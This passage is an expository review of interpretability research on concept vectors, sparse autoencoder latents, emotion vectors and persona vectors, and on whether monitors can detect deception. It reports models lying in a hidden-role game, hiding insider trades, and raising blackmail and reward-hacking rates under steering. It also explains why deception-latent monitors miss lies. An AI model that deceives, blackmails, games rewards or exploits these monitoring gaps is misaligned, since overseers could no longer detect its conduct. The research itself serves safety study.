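| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2.0 |

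In the longer lists, the overlap is three to seven times what would be expected by chance. The separation is therefore sharpest for the heads with the most extreme scores, which make up the vectors.

### The opposite of "salty"

The difference shows up clearly when the vectors steer a model. Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with three examples of one relation followed by two examples of translation from English into French, and then a new English word. Left alone, a model usually continues with translation. One prompt began with antonyms and ended with "salty". Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to "sa", the start of the French *salé*, and 2% to "sweet". The group then added a vector for ANTONYM and recorded which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points:

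| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| Open questions in French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| Multiple choice in English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

The function vector from French questions pushes the model towards *sucré* and *doux*, French words for "sweet", so it conveys the right relation but also a change of language. The function vector from multiple-choice questions mostly makes the model open a bracket, as it would before giving an option's letter. The concept vector leads to "sweet" whichever of the three sources it comes from.

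The language signal in function vectors seems fairly general. Vectors from Spanish questions raised the probability of the French translation almost as much as vectors from French questions did. With concept vectors, by contrast, the prompt determines the output language. In Spanish prompts, a concept vector from English examples pushed the model towards the Spanish antonym, such as *muerto* ("dead") for *vivo* ("alive").

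"Salty" is a favorable example, because the group had tuned the strength of the vectors and the number of heads on antonym prompts. Across the other relations, concept vectors were more consistent between formats than function vectors, but they generally had smaller effects when the formats matched.

### What stays the same and what drives the answer

Concept vectors had very little effect on prompts without any examples. They could strengthen ANTONYM in the "salty" prompt because it already contained three antonym pairs, which competed with the translations. When nothing in the prompt suggested antonyms, function vectors could still make a model produce them, but concept vectors couldn't.

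Opiełka and colleagues worried that copying outputs (patching) only between prompts of the same format had favoured format-specific heads, so they also copied them between formats. This again picked out heads from the function vectors and none of the top concept heads. The heads that represent a relation most consistently across formats are mostly different from those that make the model apply it.

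The concept heads are a natural place to look for a signal that a detector could use across formats. A probe can read a head even if that head has little influence on the answer. But such a signal may show only that a relation is present in the prompt. In the "salty" prompt, ANTONYM was present enough for a concept vector to amplify it, yet the model was about to translate. A DECEPTION detector with the same weakness might respond to any text that involves deception, whether or not the model is about to deceive anyone.

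Opiełka and colleagues offer two explanations for the split. In the first, the concept heads detect a task and the function heads carry it out. They compare this to an earlier finding that some features in a model activate when a text mentions capital cities, while others activate just before the model names one. In the second, the concept heads belong to a backup circuit that normally makes little difference. Both kinds of head sit in similar layers, which suggests that they may work in parallel rather than in sequence, but this evidence isn't conclusive.

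### Different vectors with the same effect

Two nearly orthogonal vectors can still have the same function. In the patching between formats, the most effective head's output from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer to open English questions by 0.23, compared with 0.41 for outputs from French questions. Outputs from open questions raised the probability of the right answer to multiple-choice questions by only 0.01 or 0.02. The formats are therefore partly interchangeable, but mostly in one direction, which the cosine alone would not have shown.

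In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested this on a larger scale, with 12 tasks, eight wordings of each task and six models. The wordings ranged from "The opposite of {X} is" to "antonym({X}) =". Nadaf used a simpler kind of function vector, the average state for prompts with examples minus the average state for prompts without them. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, antonym vectors gave 73.8% accuracy on the wording they came from and 74.4% on other wordings. The largest drop was for translation into Spanish, from 83.3% to 65.6%.

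The cosine between two vectors barely predicted whether one would work in place of the other. After Nadaf controlled for each pair's task, the cosine explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation in accuracy. Thousands of pairs had a cosine above 0.8 but an accuracy below 40%.

However, every one of Nadaf's wordings contained a word that identified the task, such as "antonym" or "opposite". The receiving prompt therefore already named the task, and the vector only had to help the model perform it. The experiment shows that vectors transfer between prompts that name a task in different ways, which is a smaller change than replacing the name with a set of examples. None of the wordings was multiple choice.

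Many of these vectors also don't translate into sensible words through the logit lens, even when they steer the model with over 90% accuracy. So the lexical task heads, which do translate into words, seem to be only one of the ways a model represents a task.

### Removing the heads

Adding a vector shows what effects it can have, but researchers have to remove heads to see which ones the model depends on. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, removed concept heads and function-vector heads from 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to complete abstract patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. English words, German words or symbols replaced the letters, and the questions were either open or multiple choice. Format affected performance a good deal. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 91.5% of the open questions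 in English but only 62.5% of the multiple-choice ones.

The researchers ranked the heads by each score, removed progressively more of them from the top, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing the same number of random heads. For concept heads, the largest difference was 20.7 points. In all 17 models, removing concept heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, averaged over the first 30% of heads removed.

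This suggests that models rely on concept heads to some extent, at least for this kind of puzzle, though less than on function-vector heads. However, the loss from removing concept heads peaked only after nearly a fifth of all heads had been removed. If the two rankings overlap more in longer lists, as they did in the earlier study, some of that loss may come from removing function-vector heads that also rank fairly high on the concept score.

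Pinier and colleagues warn that selecting heads by a concept score over several alphabets and formats "does not prove format invariance or causal use". In the earlier study's 1,050 prompts, about a third of the pairs with the same relation also have the same format. A head whose output was identical for prompts with the same relation and format, and unrelated for all others, would have an RSA score for concept of 0.54, even though nothing in its output carries over from one format to another. The evidence that concept vectors are largely independent of format therefore comes more from how they group and how they steer the model than from the scores used to select their heads.

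The study's main purpose was to compare the attention heads with human brains. The researchers used recordings of electrical activity over the front of people's heads as they solved the same kind of puzzle. They scored each attention head by how closely its similarities among the eight patterns matched those in the recordings. This score had almost no correlation with a head's causal effect (0.017 on average). Its correlation with the concept score averaged 0.10 and ranged from −0.20 to 0.33 across models. Resemblance to human brain activity is therefore not a reliable sign that an attention head represents a concept independently of format or drives the answer.

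Many of the most brain-like heads attended to the repeated items in a pattern. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 130 heads that did this most distinctly lowered the model's accuracy at completing patterns from 70.5% to 65.0%. A classifier trained on the outputs of later concept heads still identified the pattern in every trial, so its results did not reveal the drop in accuracy.

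## Sparse features: whether the same parts of the model respond

The attention heads in the last section are large units, and a single head can take part in many tasks. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal state into much smaller pieces, many of which have plain-English labels. If the pieces that respond to the word "deception" also responded to its definition, its translations and examples of it, a developer could monitor a model by watching a few of them.

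### How a state becomes a list of latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that approximates a state as the sum of a few directions from a long list. Each entry in the list is a latent. Researchers train the SAE on states from a finished model, whose own weights stay fixed. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, write its two steps as

f = τ(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

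x̂ = W_d f + b_d

where x is the state and f lists the activations, one per latent. The function τ sets negative or small values to zero, and a latent is active if its activation is above zero. The columns of W_d are the latents' directions, and b_e and b_d are constants. The first step, the encoder, determines which latents are active. The second, the decoder, adds up their directions to rebuild the state. A common training loss is

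loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ f_i

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt state and the second penalises latent activity, so most latents stay at zero for any given token. One SAE that Bolik and colleagues use turns the 640 numbers in a state of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, into about 16,000 latents. Roughly 60 to 150 of these are active at a time.

An SAE is trained without concept labels, so its latents are labeled afterwards. In the procedure that *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes, a language model reads ten texts that activated a latent, with the activating tokens marked, and ten that didn't. It then writes a short description of what the latent responds to.

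A latent labelled "deception and betrayal" may not represent the concept itself, because the label only summarises the texts that activated the latent. If these were news reports and novels in which people write about deception, the label would be the same whether the latent responds to the act, the topic or just the vocabulary. The label also doesn't cover texts that should have activated the latent and didn't, and a monitor needs to catch those too. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *A is for Absorption* that most studies examine the strongest activations, and that the stricter ones have mostly measured precision (how many activations fit the label) and rarely recall (how many fitting cases activate the latent).

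A single latent also seldom captures a whole concept. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and ran them through two small models. Most latents responded to only one of these concepts, but each concept was spread over many latents, and a classifier's accuracy generally levelled off only once it used about ten. Ordinary probes did better, and Mueller and colleagues recommend them when the concept is known in advance.

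### The opposite of "small"

The best evidence for shared latents comes from translation. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but reconstructs the output of the model's MLPs instead of its states. The same core latents for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages, and together they activated latents for largeness. Other latents tracked the language of the prompt, and a third group converted the concept of largeness into a word in that language.

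The sets of latents still weren't identical. The researchers grouped 27 latents as multilingual, and 20 of them were active for all three prompts. Only 10 had enough influence on the answer to appear in the simplified diagram of every prompt. The multilingual latents for LARGE also pushed more strongly towards the English word than towards its equivalents in the other languages.

The researchers then switched off the latents for ANTONYM and switched on latents for SYNONYM that they had found in an English prompt. The model gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the SMALL latents with HOT ones, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. So these latents also work in languages other than the one they were found in, though the synonym latents needed about six times their normal activation.

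To measure overlap more broadly, the team took paragraphs on many topics with their translations and divided the number of latents active in both versions by the number active in either. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers and small at both ends of the model. The proportion of latents shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports the same arrangement in other models, with shared representations followed by language-specific decoding in the later layers.

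The overlap in latents depends on the length of the text. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, noticed that longer texts shared more latents with their translations. This might have been an artefact of latents that respond to almost anything, so Jermyn and Gurnee compared the first and last sentences of paired English and French paragraphs. The last sentences overlapped more than the first in paired paragraphs, but less in unrelated ones. They conclude, as a preliminary result, that the model builds up a fuller representation as it processes more text. A bare name contains very little text, so a low overlap between a name and a full definition might partly reflect their lengths.

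Another of Anthropic's examples, a single textbook case, comes closer to comparing a name with a description. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. It never mentioned preeclampsia, the condition these signs suggest. The description still activated some latents that respond most strongly to the word "preeclampsia". When the researchers suppressed these and related latents, the model suggested decreased appetite, which fits a different diagnosis, instead of visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia.

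### What an adjective switches off

A yellow shovel is still a shovel. If latents worked like a list of properties, "yellow shovel" should keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". Bolik and colleagues tested this with 200 nouns and up to five compatible adjectives for each. They put every phrase into the sentence "This is a …" and always read the latents at the noun, where the model has already processed the adjectives. Their measure is

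lost-latent rate = (latents active for "shovel" but not for "yellow shovel") / (latents active for "shovel")

The rate was typically between 20% and 60%. It rose with the number of adjectives and was higher in deeper layers, where a single adjective switched off about half of the noun's latents. The first adjective usually switched off the most latents. The pattern was similar in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

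To find out whether the lost latents had been active earlier, the researchers applied the same SAE to states from earlier layers. Typically 50% to 80% of the latents lost in the middle layers of the Gemma models and GPT-2 Small had been active in an earlier layer, and in the Gemma models this was usually at the noun itself. The models had apparently represented these properties and then stopped representing them. In the main Gemma model, about 80% of these previously active latents had values near zero at the noun in the later layer, before the encoder applied its cut-off. The state had therefore mostly stopped pointing in their direction, but it wasn't pointing away from it. Mistral-7B was an exception, with clearly negative values for almost all of them.

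Some of the loss could come from the SAEs. One type always keeps the same number of latents active, so a new latent can become active only if another stops, but the other types lost latents too. Latents can also interfere with one another because their directions aren't perpendicular. Adding random latents' directions to a noun's state caused comparable losses in some layers, but these didn't increase with depth as the observed losses did. In artificial data with known, nearly perpendicular features, sufficiently wide SAEs kept most of the latents they should have, so combining features doesn't always cause losses this large.

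Losing half the latents doesn't necessarily mean losing half the meaning, because the count gives a barely active latent the same weight as a strong one, and the lost latents tended to have slightly less accurate labels than those that remained. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the meaning of "yellow" from the effect of adding any word before the noun. Bolik and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to paraphrases. Still, a definition changes far more of the text than an adjective does, so it would be surprising if more of the latents stayed active.

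Sets of latents also matched human concepts no better than whole states did. The researchers grouped words by how many latents they shared and compared the groups with human categories such as birds, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For Llama 3.1 8B, shared latents scored 0.30 at the best layer, compared with 0.43 for cosine similarity between whole states. In the larger Gemma models, the two methods scored roughly the same.

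### When a specific latent replaces a general one

Chanin and colleagues found a more systematic reason for a latent to stay inactive, which they call feature absorption. They asked Gemma-2-2B for the first letters of words and looked for latents that tracked each letter. One latent was active for most words starting with S, but not for "short". The model could spell "short", and a probe on the same states correctly classified it as starting with S. A different latent, which responds to variants of the word "short", was active instead.

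That second latent contained part of the direction for "starts with S". Its cosine similarity with the probe was 0.12, about a fifth of the general latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

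This happens because of the training loss. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t a perpendicular direction for everything else about "short", both of length 1, so that the state for "short" is s + t. An SAE with one latent for s and another for t needs both at strength 1, which gives a penalty of 2λ. If the second latent's direction is instead (s + t)/√2, that latent alone reconstructs the state at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both solutions reconstruct "short" perfectly, so training favours the one with the smaller penalty, in which the general "starts with S" latent stays off.

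The model's state is s + t in both cases, and its score along s is 1, so a probe that uses s detects "starts with S" whatever the SAE does. A latent can therefore be inactive because of how the SAE encodes the state, even though the model represents the feature. Absorption differs in this way from the failures of transfer in earlier sections, where the states themselves might differ between forms.

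Absorption requires only that one feature always comes with another, as "short" always comes with "starts with S". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for numbers that stops responding to dates and percentages once these have their own latents. Every concealed insider trade involves DECEPTION, so a latent for concealed trades could take over the general deception direction and leave the "deception" latent inactive in those cases. Chanin and colleagues tested only spelling, but they name deceptive behaviour as a case where such gaps would matter.

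They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in SAEs with more latents or fewer active at once. Newer training methods can reduce it. Matryoshka SAEs learn to rebuild each state from several nested subsets of their latents, which encourages the smallest subset to keep general concepts. *HiPACE* (2026) notes that they did best on a standard set of SAE tests when a moderate number of latents were active. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reduced absorption by disrupting the patterns of words that occur together in the training text. But the Gemma SAEs in Bolik and colleagues' experiment were already Matryoshka SAEs and lost latents much as the others did, so absorption probably isn't the main cause of the loss in that experiment.

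Two latents can share a direction and never be active together. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that how similar two latents' directions are places no limit on how similar their activation patterns are, or vice versa, even when the SAE reconstructs every state perfectly. If one latent responded to names of DECEPTION and another to descriptions of it, and both had the same direction, a comparison of active latents would find nothing in common between the two forms, though a probe along that direction could work on both. Counting shared latents can therefore underestimate how much two states share.

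### Deception latents while models lie

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether latents labelled as deception respond when a model lies. The test was a game based on the board game Secret Hitler. The prompt contained an invented record of earlier rounds and gave the model the role of a hidden faction leader. The other players demanded to know which side it was on. If the model told the truth, it would probably lose, and there was no way to enforce the game's law against lying. All 38 models lied at least once, though some had as few as two trials.

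The researchers examined the lies with Gemma Scope, a set of published SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most examples. They were also inactive in selected examples from an earlier study in which a model traded on inside information and hid it. Only one latent in this group, "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active. Since the game is about secret roles, that latent may have been responding to the setting and might be just as active for an honest player.

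The experiment can't distinguish between several possible explanations. The latents may respond to talk about deception but not to the act. However, the game's record also contained talk of lying, including a law against it, so latents for the topic might have been active too. Some of the labels may be wrong, or much broader than what their latents respond to. Absorption could also explain the result.

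In a second experiment, which did not use the labels, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading. They compared the latents for responses that made the trade with those for refusals, and the two groups were separate in two-dimensional plots of all the activations. However, trading isn't the same as lying, and the most distinctive latents in a parallel analysis with a smaller model's SAE had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Securities market regulation". These latents may only reflect that one group of responses was about carrying out trades. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) provides better evidence that the latents as a whole retain information about deception. Probes trained on the latents of Gemma-2-27B did about as well as probes trained on its ordinary states.

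### Steering with deception latents

DeLeeuw and colleagues also steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 latents related to deception. In this version of the game, the model had the role of the "Slugmaster" and kept lying that it was a Snail, whether they turned the latents all the way down or all the way up. Turning down a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

For BANANA, the topic and the behaviour are almost the same, because mentioning bananas is already writing about them. But a model can lie without writing about lying. "I am a Snail" is an ordinary sentence, and it is a lie only because of the role the prompt assigned earlier. A latent labelled from texts about deception may therefore control whether the model discusses deception and have little effect on whether it deceives.

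Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, got a different result from the same model. They mainly studied whether latents for deception and roleplay affect a model's claims to be conscious, but they also tested the latents on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Their steering experiments used random combinations of two to four of these latents. The model scored 0.44 for truthfulness with the latents suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified, and suppression gave the higher score in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare. Berg and colleagues suggest that the latents may belong to a general axis of honesty.

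Both scores come from a steered model, so the gap doesn't show whether suppression made the model more truthful or amplification made it less so. A model can also repeat a misconception, such as that bulls hate red, without deception. Some of the latents concerned playing a character, and the character may well believe the misconception. Amplification might also disrupt the model, and amplifying the same number of unrelated latents would show how much of the gap this explains. Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* warns that steering with several latents at once can seem to improve how a model handles what it doesn't know while actually inducing hallucinations.

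Even if we accept the result, it is compatible with the latents being inactive in the game. Steering adds a latent's direction to the model's state whether or not the latent was active, so it tests the decoder's direction, while monitoring depends on the encoder. A latent can therefore influence how a model answers questions and still be useless for monitoring. The two steering experiments are harder to reconcile, especially since both used the latent "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". Berg and colleagues combined several latents at moderate strength and scored answers to factual questions, while DeLeeuw and colleagues turned latents to their limits in a game that rewarded one particular lie. An effect on the first task may not be strong enough, or of the right kind, to change the second.

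Latents with such labels do sometimes respond to what a model is doing. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic's interpretability tools picked up features related to concealment and strategic manipulation while Claude Mythos Preview was misbehaving. But it is easier to find relevant latents among those active during known misconduct than to detect misconduct using a latent chosen in advance by its label, as a monitor must. A monitor that tracks only the "deception" latent could miss a lie that activates neighbouring latents instead.

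## Emotions and character traits: concepts shown in a situation and not named

Researchers label deception latents after training, by looking at the texts that activated them. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic instead started with 171 emotion words. They collected stories that show each emotion without naming it and computed a vector for each word from the internal states of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then tested whether the vectors responded to new situations.

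### Vectors made from stories

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) describes how Claude wrote short stories in which a character feels one of the emotions, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 stories per emotion. The prompt forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms, and required the stories to convey the emotion through actions, sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances. Models don't always follow such instructions. In an independent replication that used the same prompt with Qwen2.5-7B, the experimenter had to discard 493 of 1,300 texts, almost all because they named an emotion.

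The researchers averaged Claude's states over each story from the 50th token onwards, about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Call u_e the average for emotion e minus the average over all the stories. The vector for e is then

v_e = u_e − Σ_k (u_e · p_k) p_k

where the p_k are the directions along which the states of emotionally neutral dialogues vary most, enough of them to account for half of that variation. This second step removes differences that have little to do with emotion, such as syntax and topic.

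The emotion word only determines which stories are averaged together, but the resulting vector often promotes that word. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B and passed the vectors through the logit lens. For 57 of the 171 emotions, the emotion's own word was among the 20 tokens that the vector promoted most, out of a vocabulary of over 100,000. This connects situations to names on the output side, but it doesn't show whether the vector for grief resembles the state that the word "grief" produces when the model reads it.

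### New situations, and a change of one number

One test used 12 short messages that imply an emotion, such as "My daughter just took her first steps today!" for "happy" and "My dog passed away" for "sad". The experimenters compared the state at each message's last token with the 12 corresponding vectors. Claude's states generally matched the intended emotion best. In Llama, the right vector came first for nine messages and second or third for the other three. The cosines in Claude's plot run only from −0.10 to 0.10, so here small similarities identify the emotion because only their order matters. (Some of the "cosines" that Hong plots for Llama exceed 1, which is impossible. They are probably dot products that haven't been divided by the state's length, which wouldn't change the order of the vectors for a given message.)

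Another test kept the wording fixed and changed only a number. One template was "I just took [X] mg of Tylenol for my back pain", with doses from 500 mg to a dangerous 8,000 mg. As the dose rose, the states of both models moved towards the "afraid" vector. Hong tested six templates with four emotions each, and 19 of the 24 trends in Llama went in the predicted direction, compared with 12 expected by chance. Twenty of the trends were strong (a rank correlation above 0.7 in absolute value), so at least one strong trend went the wrong way.

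The number test gives better evidence that the vectors respond to what a text implies than the stories or the messages do. "My dog passed away" contains words that people often use when they are sad, but the digits 8000 are frightening only once the model connects them with a drug.

### Effects on behaviour

Sofroniew and colleagues also had Claude choose between pairs of activities, 64 in all, that ranged from helpful to unsafe. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. According to Hong's side-by-side comparison, the activation of the "blissful" vector on an activity had a correlation of 0.71 with the activity's rating, and the correlation for "hostile" was −0.74. Adding the "blissful" vector at the tokens that described an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303, on a scale from roughly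 500 to 3,000. Steering with the vectors also increased blackmail and reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task without properly doing it, as van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*

In Llama, the correlations were nearly the same (0.70 for "content" and −0.71 for "hostile"), but steering had the opposite effect. "Content" lowered ratings by 4.6 points and "hostile" raised them by 0.7. Only 3 of the 35 vectors Hong tried changed the ratings in the expected direction. According to Hong, a positive vector makes Llama reject the unsafe and unpleasant activities so strongly that the average falls. An earlier run without some of these activities gave a small effect in the expected direction. But Claude's test included the same activities, so the two models must differ in some other way too.

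The effects in Llama are also about fifty times smaller. Llama's ratings cover a narrower range than Claude's, but by a factor of four at most, so the range can't explain the whole difference. Hong steered at a single layer, and the original study may have used several. The effects follow a very regular pattern across the 35 emotions (a correlation of −0.96), so they aren't just noise, but they hardly change what Llama prefers.

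*Gemotions*, a replication on Google's Gemma 4 31B, reports that steering changed how often the model resorted to blackmail in a test scenario. The rate was 86% without steering, 89% with "desperate" added, 91% with "calm" subtracted and 82% with "calm" added. The rates fall in the expected order, but each comes from only 100 trials, and chance could easily explain how far each steered rate is from 86%. So most of the evidence that the vectors drive behaviour in the way their labels suggest comes from Claude.

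### Where the replications agree

Psychologists often arrange emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense or excited they are). The two directions along which Claude's emotion vectors varied most had correlations of 0.81 and 0.66 with people's ratings of valence and arousal. Every replication also found valence. In Gemma 4 31B, the main direction ran from "terrified" and "tormented" to "cheerful" and "optimistic" at all 11 layers tested. Van der Ben and colleagues found peak correlations of 0.72 to 0.83 in two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

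The depth at which valence appeared was less consistent across models. It was nearly absent from the first half of Apertus and then appeared abruptly. In the small Gemma model, it was strongest in the early layers and faded later. The direction of valence also changed from layer to layer, so a detector built at one layer can't simply be moved to another.

Arousal replicated poorly. The second direction in Gemma 4 31B separated stubborn and vindictive states from peaceful ones, which is a different distinction. Van der Ben and colleagues ran both of their models on two sets of stories, one written by each model. The arousal correlation was at most 0.21 with Apertus's stories but 0.41 to 0.45 with Gemma's, whichever model processed them. They suspect that Gemma's stories contain more physical signs of excitement. With only nine stories per emotion, the results may also be noisy, but they show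 that a vector built from examples depends on what those examples contain.

### Whether the surrounding words are enough

A story about grief can avoid the word "grief" and still contain "funeral", "widow" and "empty". Barenholtz tested how well such words identify an emotion by replacing the language model with fixed word vectors such as word2vec's. He averaged the vectors of each story's words, ignoring their order, and otherwise followed Anthropic's method for 12 emotions, using the Qwen stories. On new topics, the averages separated stories about an emotion from the others with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. Classifying stories by these averages gave the right emotion out of 12 for 41% to 51% of them, compared with 8% for guessing.

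Barenholtz also built directions from the 12 emotion words alone, and these gave an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80 on the same stories. This is a true test of transfer from a name to a situation, and the directions do reasonably well even though no model has processed the text. A language model that recognises emotions in such stories may therefore be relying largely on which words tend to occur together. Barenholtz didn't have Claude's stories, so he couldn't measure how much better Claude does than word associations. He notes that his method can't reproduce the number test or the steering results.

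*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) used texts that make it harder to rely on such words. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 vignettes with no emotion words. One describes a kitchen table set for two, with one plate untouched, cold coffee, and a photo beside a small urn. Each emotion appeared in three different kinds of situation, so that a detector couldn't succeed by recognising just one of them, such as bereavement. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) reports that a standard emotion classifier identified 5.2% of the emotions in similar vignettes, compared with 82.5% when the text contained emotion words.

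Keeman could perfectly separate the vignettes from neutral texts using the internal states of six models with one to nine billion parameters. Probes that sorted the texts into eight emotions had an AUROC 1% to 7% lower on vignettes than on texts that named the emotion, and the gap was smaller in the larger models. But Keeman read the states just after the word "Answer", when the model was about to name the emotion. Preparing the answer may itself make the states for the two kinds of text alike, which is also a weakness of the states read at the arrow in the reverse-dictionary tests.

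Keeman also compared naming and showing by patching, copying states from texts that named an emotion into runs on vignettes that showed one without naming it. This made the models better at identifying the vignette's emotion, whatever emotion the source text had named. If the copied state had carried GRIEF in a form the model could use, it should have pushed the answer towards grief, even for a vignette about rage. Keeman concludes that the patch transfers the fact that something emotional is happening, but not which emotion it is.

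Named and shown emotions may therefore share something broader than any one emotion. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) found something similar in two small models, where the space spanned by the emotion vectors covered 41% to 67% of a direction trained to separate positive from negative text. In Gemma 4 31B, five directions accounted for 70% of the variation among all 171 vectors at layer 40. A "desperate" detector might respond to distress in general, so texts about fear or sadness would be a stricter control than cheerful ones.

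### Human labels for a model's states

Another objection is that human emotion words may be the wrong labels for these vectors. *When Emotion Descriptors Fail*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of them may have functions with no clear human counterpart. Its main example is the "desperate" vector, which is linked to reward hacking. The "afraid" vector's response to a Tylenol dose could likewise be part of how the model assesses risk. The essay also suggests that a single vector may combine several mechanisms, and calls for names that describe what the vectors do in the model.

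The objection has some force because the method produces one vector for each word on the list, so it can't reveal a state that people have no word for. Grouping the vectors into families such as fear and anger, as *Gemotions* does, doesn't help, since they all came from human emotion words.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) raises a related doubt from neuroscience. Human emotions don't have uniform neural signatures, so having one consistent vector per emotion would, if anything, make a model less like people. The paper also notes that Anthropic doesn't claim Claude feels anything, only that some of its states function like emotions. That narrower claim is enough for detecting a concept, because a vector labelled "afraid" can be useful if it responds reliably to frightening situations, whatever else it does. But the label may not predict the effect of steering with the vector,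 as the reversal in Llama shows.

The vectors also come from reading about other people's emotions. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) notes that Claude represents the emotion of whoever is speaking separately from the other party's, and that the speaker representations overlap with the vectors from third-person stories. The overlap may not be complete in other models. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) used only third-person passages to compare 12 models, because role-play and first-person writing can shift the direction researchers extract.

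### From a written trait to a persona vector

Persona vectors come from text that the model itself writes. Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 for traits such as evil, sycophancy (agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right) and a tendency to hallucinate. The starting point is a description of the trait in ordinary language. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) sets out a version of the method:

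1. A language model writes a one-sentence description of the trait, a scoring guide, and five pairs of system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation. One prompt in each pair demands the trait and the other demands its opposite.
2. The model under study answers 240 questions under each of the ten prompts, which gives 2,400 answers.
3. A judge model scores the answers, and the researchers drop those that don't follow their prompt.
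4. They average the states over the tokens of the remaining answers and take the difference of means between answers with the trait and answers with its opposite.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied much the same procedure to 240 traits. The procedure doesn't always work as intended. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, too few answers for "evil" passed the filter, so that vector was based on unfiltered answers and may partly reflect answers in which the model was told to be evil but wasn't.

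The vectors track traits fairly well. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), a language model wrote system prompts for five levels of a trait, and the score along the vector generally rose in proportion to the level, though only weakly for hallucination. That experiment compared the vector with the instructions, not with the model's later behaviour. *PERSONA* (2026) measured behaviour by giving steered models a standard personality questionnaire. Their scores changed roughly in proportion to the strength of the vector, except for "dependable", where the model may already have been close to the maximum. Keeman also cites Chen and colleagues' finding that the vectors predict how further training will change a model's personality.

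Both the prompts and the questionnaire involve traits that someone asked for or added. Research on lying has more directly tested the separate question of whether a vector responds when a model misbehaves without being told to.

### One trait from three kinds of text

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, tested whether the form of the text used to make a persona vector matters. The base version of OLMo-3 7B hasn't been trained to follow instructions, so they had it continue three kinds of text about a character called Alex. One kind described Alex ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm") and asked what he would do in some situation. The other two were a dialogue and a narrative. The researchers made an "evil" vector from each kind and used it to steer the model on all three. The table shows how much the evil score rose, on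 a scale from 0 to 100. Without steering, the score was between 1 and 2.

| Source of the vector | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogue | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Narrative | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

Every vector had some effect on every kind of text, although the smallest increase, 3.7, wasn't statistically significant. The kind of text the model was writing mattered more than where the vector came from. The narrative vector even worked better on dialogues than the dialogue vector did.

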